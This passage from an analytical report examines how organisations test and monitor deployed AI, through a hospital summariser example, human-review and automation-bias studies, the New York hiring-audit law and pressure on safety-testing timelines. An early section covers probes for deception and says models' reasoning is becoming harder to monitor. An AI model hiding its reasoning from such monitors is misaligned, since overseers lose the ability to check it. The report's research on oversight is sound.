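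To check a new text, the probe multiplies the new activations by the matching numbers and adds the results:

score = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃

where v is the direction and h holds the new activations. If these are (0.7, 0.1, 0.3), the score is 0.56 + 0 + 0.105, or about 0.67. If they are (0.1, 0.9, 0), it is 0.08. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the first text and ignore the second. Real probes work with thousands of numbers and look for something more useful than cats, such as deception or a prohibited subject. They are cheap because the model has already computed the activations, and the quick first check in *Constitutional Classifiers++* works this way.

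Developers are more interested in such monitors now because reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute also judged that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

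In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is unclear whether current approaches are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to detect lies with detailed maps of a model's features generally did no better than simpler techniques.

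Running a probe requires access to the model's activations. The developer has this access, and so does an organisation that hosts an open-weight model, though it also needs staff who can build the probe. The hospital rents its model through a vendor, so it can only ask whether the developer monitors internal signals and whether it tells customers about any alarms.

By contrast, the automatic check of each summary against the record's allergy field needs no access to the model. It costs little, and staff can understand why it raised an alarm. But it can't find an allergy that appears only in a scanned letter, and it may raise a false alarm when the summary uses a brand name and the record uses a generic one.

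### Obstacles to monitoring in practice

Organisations that want to monitor a deployed system get little practical guidance. NIST held three workshops on the subject in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten US federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report that methods and tools lack trusted standards. Workshop participants often didn't know what to measure, or what to do when a monitor found something unusual.

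Much of the difficulty arises because each use needs its own monitoring. The hospital's allergy rule would be useless to a bank, so a software company has less reason to sell it as a standard product. Judging whether outputs are right also requires correct answers to compare them with, and in live use these often arrive late or never. The hospital may learn of a missing allergy only after a patient reacts to a drug, or not at all if the doctor prescribes something else.

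Deployers also can't see much of what they are supposed to monitor. Even a vendor willing to share its logs may not be able to do so lawfully, because they can contain personal data. Staff may use AI tools through personal accounts, which the hospital's monitoring won't cover. Several participants worried about vendors that release new features faster than a customer can work out how to monitor them.

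User feedback is a poor substitute. One participant pointed out that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Busy doctors would probably do the same, so a low number of complaints would be weak evidence that the summaries were good.

Cost was another common complaint, including the cost of computing, hiring qualified staff and keeping a person involved. Rao and colleagues also cite the concern that reviewers can't keep up as a system grows. The hospital could face this problem if it introduced the summariser in one clinic, where two doctors checked everything, and then extended it to 20 clinics with the same two doctors.

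NIST's report lists problems that experts raised but doesn't estimate how common or serious each one is. Questions about how people interact with AI systems made up a larger share of what workshop participants said than of the literature, which suggests that research is thinnest in this area. The hospital's concern that doctors will stop opening the record falls within it.

### Do people catch AI errors?

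Human checking was the most common method in the survey by Pan and colleagues, and VentureBeat's August survey found more firms expecting to keep human approval. Experiments give less reason for confidence in it, because people catch some AI errors but accept many others, particularly when the AI is usually right.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

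This pattern makes sense if a reviewer's usefulness depends on knowing when the AI is wrong. A reviewer who is worse at the task than the AI will overrule some correct answers and accept some incorrect ones. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so a reviewer who improved results then might not now. A doctor with the full record open can still tell whether a summary omits an allergy, but it is less certain that the doctor will check.

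Over-reliance on AI advice affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

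Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The study was small, and its rate of 12 errors in 40 is far higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. Reviewers might do worse with a lower error rate, because they would have less reason to expect a fault.

Research on visual search supports this concern. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Reading a summary is a different task, so these figures don't apply directly. But the hospital's worst faults might occur in only one summary in a thousand, and its doctors would be looking for missing information, which seems harder to notice than something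 present.

### What makes review work better

Reviewers rely less on an AI if they have to think first. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a hospital that lets doctors choose the review screen they like most may get the least effective one.

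For the summariser, a doctor could list the patient's allergies from the record before seeing the summary, and software could then compare the list with the summary. This would take longer than clicking "approve", but the doctor would be checking the record, which is the step that catches omissions.

Time is the main constraint. A doctor can tell in two minutes whether a summary is readable, but finding everything it left out means reading the whole record, which might take 20 minutes. At 2,000 summaries a week, that would take about 667 hours of doctors' time and cancel most of the summariser's benefit. The hospital therefore has to choose between a shallow check of everything and a thorough check of something narrower, such as allergies alone or a random sample.

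It can also test its reviewers as it would an LLM judge, by deleting allergies from some summaries and counting how many deletions they notice. If the doctors notice 30 of 50 deletions in a practice batch, their detection rate is about 60%. Without a trial like this, it knows that a doctor checks every summary but not how many faults those checks catch. The doctors should not know which batch contains the deletions, since they would otherwise read it more carefully than usual.

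Human review may still be worthwhile for reasons other than its detection rate. Reviewers can notice kinds of fault that nobody had listed, as happened when a user found a chatbot patronising. They can also take responsibility for a decision in a way that software cannot. Neither benefit is a reason to assume that reviewers will catch known faults.

### Comparing and combining the three

The methods differ most in who can adopt them:

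| Method | Who can adopt it | Main costs for the hospital | How far the evidence carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The developer. The hospital can only choose a model | Comparing models and testing the finished product | Some training carries over to new test scenarios, but little evidence concerns ordinary faults such as omissions |
| Input and output classifiers, simple rules | The developer, the vendor or the hospital, if it has the data | Set-up, computing, false alarms, staff to answer alarms | Strong results for narrow classes of content. Rates need measuring again for any other use |
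| Monitors of internal signals | Whoever holds the model's weights | Usually none directly, but the hospital depends on the developer | Useful in some filters, unproven for many serious failures |
| Human review | Any organisation with qualified staff | Staff time, every week | Over-reliance appears in many tasks, but its size depends on the task and the reviewers |

A hospital would normally use several of these methods together. If two checks fail independently, the share of faults that get past both is the product of their miss rates. A rule that catches 80% of missing allergies and a doctor who catches half of the rest would together miss 10% of them (0.20 × 0.50).

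The checks may not be independent, however. Doctors who know that a software rule checks for missing allergies may stop looking themselves. Suppose the summariser omits 100 allergies a year and doctors would catch half of them without the rule. With the rule in place, they become careless and catch only a tenth of the omissions that reach them. If the rule catches 80 omissions, the doctors miss 18 of the remaining 20, so patients are still much safer than before. If it catches only 40, the doctors miss 54 of the remaining 60, which is more than the 50 they would have missed without the rule.

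## Why do familiar methods persist?

A hospital may read all of this evidence and still keep the checks it already uses. A critic might say that familiarity has overridden effectiveness. To support that claim, the critic would need to show four things:

1. A better method existed, and it was better by enough to justify the cost of switching.
2. The people who made the decision knew about it.
3. They could have used it, given their staff, data, budget and access to the system.
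4. They declined it for a reason other than effectiveness.

Suppose the hospital checks its summariser with a groundedness score, although a test on records that contain allergies would find far more omissions. The hospital has overridden effectiveness only if the committee knew the allergy test was better, could have run it, and kept the score for another reason, such as managers being used to seeing it in their monthly report. This excludes cases where nobody there has thought of the allergy test, the vendor won't allow it, or the committee sincerely believes that the groundedness score catches missing allergies.

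From outside, all of these hospitals look the same. Counting the organisations that use a familiar method therefore can't show why they use it.

### Copying other organisations

In an established field, organisations tend to become more alike even as each tries to improve. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) attributed this more to the state and the professions than to competition. Regulators and funders can press organisations to conform. People with the same professional training take the same methods from one employer to the next. Organisations also copy others when they are unsure what works.

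One example is WNET, a public television station in New York that had lost much of its government funding. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) reports that consultants recommended a more top-down structure to make the station seem modern, and that WNET, which had many small, independent departments, came to look like any other broadcaster.

In a later lecture on the paper, Powell (2023) said that competition is enough to explain why organisations are alike if it is fierce and only the best performers survive, but that imitation becomes more likely when success is ambiguous or unpredictable. The second condition describes AI testing in hospitals fairly well, because a missing allergy may never come to light and a hospital can't easily tell whether its tests are any good.

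Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, tested whether companies copied each other when choosing investment banks to advise them on acquisitions, using 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Companies copied choices that were common and choices made by companies with particular features. They copied choices that seemed to have turned out well only when the results were highly visible. Uncertainty increased the copying of common choices, but not of successful ones.

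This is good evidence that companies imitate each other, but not that imitation overrides their own judgement, since a bank that many companies hire may well be the best one. Following the majority can be reasonable for a buyer with little information of its own, but the majority may know less than its size suggests. If one hospital adopts a groundedness score and 19 others copy it, the next hospital learns little more from all 20 than from the first.

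Powell also asks what happens when the pressures conflict, for example when professions disagree. A hospital's engineers might want to copy a software company's automated tests while its doctors want to copy clinical audit. The theory suggests that each group will favour what it knows, but it doesn't predict which group will win.

### Procedures that make an organisation look responsible

An organisation may also keep a procedure because others expect to see it. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that adopting accepted procedures makes an organisation more legitimate and more likely to survive, whether or not the procedures work. A "No Smoking" sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. An economic analysis may make a plan more credible to investors even if nobody has read it, and if the plan fails, managers can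 point to the analysis as proof that they were careful.

Meyer and Rowan expected this to matter most where results are hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to establish that a school has taught a pupil badly. A clinical summary falls between the two. A doctor can check one summary against the record, but a hospital board can see only that tests took place and can't easily see how many omissions they missed.

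A hospital that knowingly chose a respectable test over a better one to gain legitimacy would meet the last of the four conditions, because legitimacy is a reason other than effectiveness. But Meyer and Rowan illustrate their theory without showing that the organisations in their examples passed over a better procedure. An organisation can also use a visible procedure alongside an effective one. If the hospital reports a benchmark score to its regulator and separately tests for missing allergies, the benchmark hasn't displaced the allergy test. A legally required procedure, such as New York City's bias audits of hiring software, doesn't displace other tests either, as long as the organisation can still afford them.

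Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, make a similar argument about workplace safety. "Safety work" is what an organisation does to manage safety, and the "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. They regard safety work as mainly a performance. Showing that injuries have been prevented is extremely difficult, so organisations offer evidence of the activity instead. At the hospital, the number of summaries that doctors signed would be evidence of safety work, but the number of missing allergies they caught would be better evidence of patient safety.

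Rae and Provan argue that safety work may be necessary even when it prevents no injuries, because an organisation that can't convince others it is doing enough may be unable to carry on its main business. For example, a hospital whose board has no report on an AI summariser might have to withdraw it, even if it was helping patients.

The critical blog post *Smoke screen safety* lists four kinds of safety work. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work involves setting and following rules, and physical safety work changes the workplace itself. In the hospital, a staff briefing on responsible AI would be social work, a report to the regulator would be demonstrated work, and a sign-off policy would be administrative work. Building the automatic allergy check would be the closest to physical work.

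The blog post objects that this division already assumes what safety is, and argues that safety means helping people tackle risk. The objection has some force, because a doctor who takes the time to open a confusing record makes a patient safer, but doing so doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds.

In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied how safety staff spend their time. The staff concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, and found it hard to make physical changes. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and they did not use safety science to guide their practice.

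Most of this looks more like a lack of knowledge than an override, since people who don't use the research may not know that a better method exists. The finding that line managers' objectives took priority over the safety staff's advice is closer to an override. It would be one if the advice was to adopt a more effective method that the organisation could afford, and the managers understood this.

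### Employers who prefer interviews

The best evidence comes from hiring. Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, asks why employers rely on unstructured interviews when standardised tests usually predict performance better. In one survey he cites, 201 human resources executives rated the unstructured interview above every written test listed. A separate analysis of research on sales jobs found that each of those tests predicted performance better than the interview.

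Other research found that human resources staff were well aware of the interview's limits, so ignorance doesn't fully explain why interviews persist. In an experiment with hypothetical candidates, retail managers gave more weight to whatever the interview had measured. When the interview assessed extraversion and a written test assessed mental ability, they put more emphasis on extraversion. When the researchers swapped the two methods, the managers put more emphasis on mental ability.

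Adding intuition can make a prediction worse. In a 1943 study of students at the University of Minnesota, school rank and a test score together correlated at 0.45 with academic results. When counsellors added their own judgement, the correlation fell to 0.35. The share of variation explained (the square of the correlation) fell from about 20% to 12%.

Defenders of intuition reply that an expert notices exceptions that a formula misses, such as a newly broken leg that will keep someone from going to the cinema. Highhouse accepts that this can happen but thinks it rarely matters. He cites a 1971 study of a graduate admissions committee in which a simple formula reproduced part of the committee's judgements. That part correlated at 0.25 with the students' later results. The remainder, which included any exceptions the members had spotted, correlated at 0.01.

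Employers had a better method, and many knew about it. Most could presumably have given a written test, although Highhouse acknowledges that office politics and the law sometimes got in the way. It is less clear why they chose not to. In another survey, 206 human resources professionals agreed by more than three to one that tests were effective, and by a similar margin that an informal discussion reveals more. Highhouse sees a conflict between what they knew and what they believed. But someone can consistently think that tests are good and conversations are better, and an employer who thinks so is mistaken about effectiveness.

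Highhouse also suggests that managers are reluctant to use tests because using them would undermine their own credibility as judges of people. Managers who acted on that reason, rather than on effectiveness, would meet all four conditions, but his evidence doesn't show how many did.

A familiar method can seem more reliable than a new one because nobody has measured how often it fails. In hiring, a test has a known error rate but an interviewer's intuition does not, so the interviewer can seem more reliable. Similarly, a hospital might reject an LLM judge that misses 20% of omissions in favour of doctors whose own miss rate nobody has checked.

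Experience may not correct the error. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on Highhouse's article, notes that managers often hear nothing more about the candidates they rejected and probably assume the rejections were right. Likewise, a hospital never learns what a test it didn't run would have found.

The parallel has limits, because interviewers are trying to predict years of someone's behaviour, while a doctor can check a summary against the record. Expert judgement should therefore be more useful for testing a summariser than for choosing a salesperson.

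### The evidence from AI

Machine learning researchers have tended to reuse the same datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues examined dataset use between 2015 and 2020. They found that researchers working on a given task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, and that datasets from a few elite institutions accounted for much of the use across the field. Ott and colleagues (2022) mapped 3,765 benchmarks for language and images, and found that many were never widely used and that scores on a large share of them quickly approached the maximum.

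Use would also concentrate on a few datasets if those were the best ones, or if researchers wanted to compare their results with earlier work. Usage counts can't distinguish between these explanations. The counts also concern researchers, while the product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed ran no full benchmark suites.

Some of those teams did use metrics that predate large language models, including BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by how many words or phrases it shares with a reference text. Such a metric can give a high score to a dangerous mistake. If the reference is "The patient is allergic to penicillin", the summary "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" contains all six of its words and scores 100% for recall. The accurate summary "Penicillin allergy recorded" contains only one of the six and scores 17%.

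For checking allergies, almost any method that takes account of meaning would be better than BLEU or ROUGE. But van der Maden and colleagues don't report whether the people using these metrics had considered an alternative or how much weight they gave the scores. Zhou and colleagues thought that evaluating systems for academic papers pushed people towards familiar metrics, which is plausible but does little to explain why a company would choose one.

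In the Singapore pilot, the familiar choice also seems to have been the effective one. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes use-case test data as the default in most cases and as "conceptually familiar" to business and data science teams. Such data also helped teams answer questions about a particular application that they could not answer with general benchmarks. Teams made little use of BLEU and similar measures but adopted LLM judges readily, so they can't have been very attached to old methods.

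Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers' own red teams have a "familiarity blind spot". Adult technical staff test for the failures they can imagine, and a prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may seem like ordinary conversation to a child. They don't compare what different teams found. Even if they are right, a team that can't imagine a failure hasn't knowingly rejected a test for it.

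Sometimes a new method displaces a better, familiar one. In one of the clearest cases, Microsoft teams studied by Nahar and colleagues used LLM judges to check the syntax of code, which ordinary software does more effectively.

| Case | Did a better method exist? | Did the deciders know of it? | Could they have used it? | Did they decline it for another reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' preference for interviews | Yes | Many did | Usually | Some may have, to protect their credibility |
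| Researchers' reuse of datasets | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| BLEU and ROUGE in AI products | Yes, for checking facts | Not shown | Probably | Not shown |
| Use-case test data in Singapore | Not shown, and the familiar method suited the task | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| LLM judges for code syntax | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Not shown |

None of the AI cases passes the test, but hardly anyone has collected the evidence that would reveal an override, so we can't conclude that overrides are rare. Deng and colleagues found very few controlled experiments in their review of industry practice. An organisation's own records could settle a particular case if they showed which methods it considered, what it knew about each one's detection rate, and why it chose as it did.

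### When keeping the old method makes sense

An organisation can also have good reasons to stay with a familiar method. It already has the data and trained staff, who know the method's faults and can allow for them. For example, doctors who have audited summaries for a year may know that they tend to miss omissions from scanned letters, and can spend more time on those letters.

Changing methods also makes results harder to compare. Suppose the old method finds 60% of the summariser's faults and the new one finds 70%. If the number of faults falls from 100 to 90 in the year the hospital switches, the number found rises from 60 to 63, and the summariser seems to have got worse. The hospital can avoid this by running both methods for a while, but then it has to pay for both.

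A new method may also not be better than the familiar one. New technology is often inferior to the old at first, according to *Improving the Development, Acceptance, and Use of New Technology*, so waiting to adopt it can be wise.

Whether to switch depends on how much the new method would save and for how long. Switching pays if

T × (N × G × (d₂ − d₁) − e) > K

where T is the number of years the hospital would use the new method, N is the number of serious faults a year, G is the cost of missing one, d₁ and d₂ are the detection rates of the old and new methods, e is the extra yearly running cost and K is the one-off cost of switching.

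Suppose a hospital has 10 serious faults a year, each costing $20,000 if missed, and a new method would raise the detection rate from 60% to 70%. The hospital would catch one more fault a year, saving $20,000. If the new method costs $5,000 a year more to run, the net gain is $15,000 a year. Retraining staff, rebuilding the test and running both methods for a time would cost $40,000, which the hospital would recover in about two years and eight months.

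| Situation | Net gain per year | Total after the cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital will replace the summariser in two years | $15,000 | −$10,000 |
| It will keep the summariser for five years | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Five years, with a 30% chance that the new method finds only 50% of faults | $3,000 | −$25,000 |
| Five years, and each missed fault costs $200,000 | $195,000 | $935,000 |

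In the first and third situations, the hospital should keep the old method even though it expects the new one to find more faults. When a missed fault is very expensive, the cost of switching hardly matters.

A hospital in the third situation also shouldn't treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. Suppose a $5,000 trial with deleted allergies would reveal whether the new method finds 70% of faults. There is a 70% chance that the trial confirms this, in which case the hospital switches and gains $35,000 before the cost of the trial. Otherwise it keeps the old method and loses only the $5,000. The expected gain is 0.7 × $35,000 − $5,000, or $19,500. A hospital could reasonably decline to switch without a trial, but uncertainty wouldn't explain why it refused the trial too.

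Money the hospital has already spent on its old method should not affect the decision, because keeping the method won't recover it. In practice, past investment does seem to influence people. *Improving the Development, Acceptance, and Use of New Technology* gives the example of tyre manufacturers in the early 1970s that had invested in plants for cross-ply tyres and were slow to recognise the shift to radials.

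## When do political and commercial interests decide the method?

Lobbyists, governments and companies facing launch deadlines try to influence how AI systems are tested, and some say so openly. It is much harder to show that they led anyone to knowingly adopt a worse method. New York City's law on hiring software is an unusually well-documented case because the drafts, comments, one lobbyist's email and many of the resulting audits are public.

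### How New York narrowed its hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies in the city that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Each year an independent auditor must check the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

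According to Vice's *Business Lobby Tries to Weaken Law Regulating Bias in Hiring Algorithms*, the original 2020 bill would have required software developers to test their tools before selling them, and it also covered disability and age. After more than a year of inaction, a revised bill appeared on 9 November 2021, and the city council passed it the next day at the request of Mayor Bill de Blasio. The new version moved the duty from developers to employers and dropped disability and age.

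The city had at least one practical reason for moving the duty. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law and an analysis of 46 public comments, reports that many developers are based outside the city's jurisdiction. But auditors then had to get their data from vendors that the law did not bind, and one auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to complying.

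Lobbying continued after the law passed. In November 2022 Kathryn Wylde, head of the Partnership for New York City, which represents large employers such as IBM, Citi and Pfizer, emailed supporters of the law to ask them to back an amendment that would remove the audit. She argued that nobody had set standards for such an audit and that employers lacked data on candidates' race. The Partnership also wanted to drop the requirement to notify candidates ten days in advance. Wylde told Vice that she did not oppose audits in principle but wanted standards first.

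Meanwhile, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was deciding which tools the law covered. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 49% of the weight and an interview 51% would normally be exempt.

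Civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" condition, and industry wanted to keep it. The department could hardly have deleted words in the law itself, but it could have interpreted them more broadly. Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Some interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said the same.

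Industry did not get everything it asked for. The final rule still required the audit and the ten-day notice when it took effect in July 2023, and it defined artificial intelligence more broadly than the previous draft. One hiring platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team, which the rule does not allow. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, asked for a health care exemption in its comment on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), saying the notice period would delay the hiring of nurses.

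The email is good evidence of what employers wanted and the reasons they gave, but not of why the council or the department narrowed the law. Groves and colleagues have evidence that lobbying influenced the definition, but a regulator can accept a lobbyist's argument because it finds the argument convincing.

### The impact ratio

The department chose the impact ratio as the law's measure of bias, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. MIND Interview used the same metric in the Singapore pilot.

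In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The ratio for women is 47.0% divided by 48.0%, or about 0.98.

US enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets no threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might face a discrimination claim under another.

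The ratio is easy to calculate but unreliable for small groups. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women and 215 of 412 white men, a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more of those women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The department lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This keeps auditors from drawing conclusions from a handful of people, but they may then never assess whether the tool treats those groups fairly.

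Missing data is a bigger problem. The example leaves out 250 applicants whose sex or race was unknown. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate how much such gaps could matter. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the result if every unknown applicant belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit is the result if it selected them all. In the department's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and the reported ratio is 0.84. If all 250 unknown applicants were Black, the selection rate could be anywhere from 26.6% to 65.6%, and the ratio from 0.51 to 1.27.

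Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is unlikely to hold. When they applied it to published audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest.

For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men. The audit firm Holistic AI warned the department of a related weakness, that certain distributions of scores could make the metric misleading.

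The department therefore knew of criticisms before it adopted the rule. One public comment also suggested looking at factors beyond impact ratios. This does not amount to an override, which requires that the decision-makers knew of a better method, could have used it and declined it for a reason other than effectiveness. The department said it wanted to be consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection. A more informative audit might compare candidates' scores with their later performance, but employers have no performance data for people they rejected. The department may have thought the impact ratio was the best measure that every employer could calculate.

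### What employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The 267 employers with open jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have published the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using the tools for jobs in the city.

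Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market score below that, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio could help someone sue the employer, and Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may see a fine as the smaller risk. This commercial motive is plausible, but the researchers infer it from employers' incentives and auditors' accounts.

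Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of these had at least one ratio below 0.8. They counted audits instead of ratios, so the two results are closer than they look. They also found some audits that could not have detected bias. The rule allows "test data" where an employer has too few real applicants, and one auditor used a random number generator to produce the scores, so the results reflected the generator instead of the hiring tool.

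Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

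The department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. A lack of staff or training could explain both omissions as easily as a political wish to spare employers.

### A new mandate for the US testing institute

Governments also choose which risks their own testers examine. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute's 2024 strategy had covered risks to individual rights as well as to national security and public safety. Lutnick said the new centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It would also look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems.

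His explanation, quoted by CIO Dive, was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and had limited innovators. Carvao (2025), a critic of the change, sees a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie saw more continuity and, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission" under a new name.

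The tests seem to have changed less than the mandate. The old institute's published tests from late 2024 already concentrated on biology, hacking and software development, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the centre's main work as largely the same. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new mandate probably did more to rule out future work on subjects such as discrimination than to stop existing work.

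The centre has since had trouble getting its results published and used. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The centre's tests also seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict exports of two Anthropic models.

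In August 2026 the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later it still had not released the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not judge the tests.

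The new list of risks does not fit the definition of an override very well. The government openly changed its priorities for political reasons, and a test for hacking ability looks for a different harm from discrimination, so it is not a worse method for the same task. The ban on publishing is a better candidate, because a published assessment is more useful to a deployer than a secret one and the centre could clearly produce one. But some results could help attackers, and Transformer does not report the administration's reason for the ban.

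### Buying neutral AI

The federal government is also a very large deployer, and it has set political conditions for the models it buys. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not distort its answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

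The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers. This was a real fault that a buyer could reasonably want to test for. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the government is using its purchasing power to impose its own ideology and discourage work on reducing real bias.

The order does not prescribe a particular test. A vendor can show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. In its December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office asked agencies to obtain basic documentation about a model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Much of this evidence concerns how the vendor built the model, and user reports are a weak substitute for a test.

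An agency could use many paired prompts to test whether a model helps one political side more than the other. For example, it might ask the model to argue for a higher minimum wage and then against one, and compare how often the model refuses and how good its arguments are. The method works best for questions on which reasonable people disagree. If one prompt in a pair asks the model to defend a false claim about vaccines, treating both prompts equally may conflict with truth-seeking.

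The political motive is explicit in this case, but the order does not require agencies to give up a better test. An agency can check a benefits chatbot for political slant and also check whether it gives the correct benefit amounts. Political interests would override the choice of method if the agency knowingly dropped the accuracy test to make room for a less useful neutrality test.

### Short deadlines and dependent evaluators

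Commercial pressure is easiest to see just before a release. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. Employees said they felt pressed to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of newer OpenAI models had days for work that had once taken months. The company attributed the shorter times partly to automated tests.

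More recently, NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed on a period of five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

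A simple model gives an idea of what this could cost. Suppose a team would find 90% of a system's problems in 20 days, and each remaining problem is equally likely to turn up on any given day. After t days the team will have found

1 − 0.1^(t/20)

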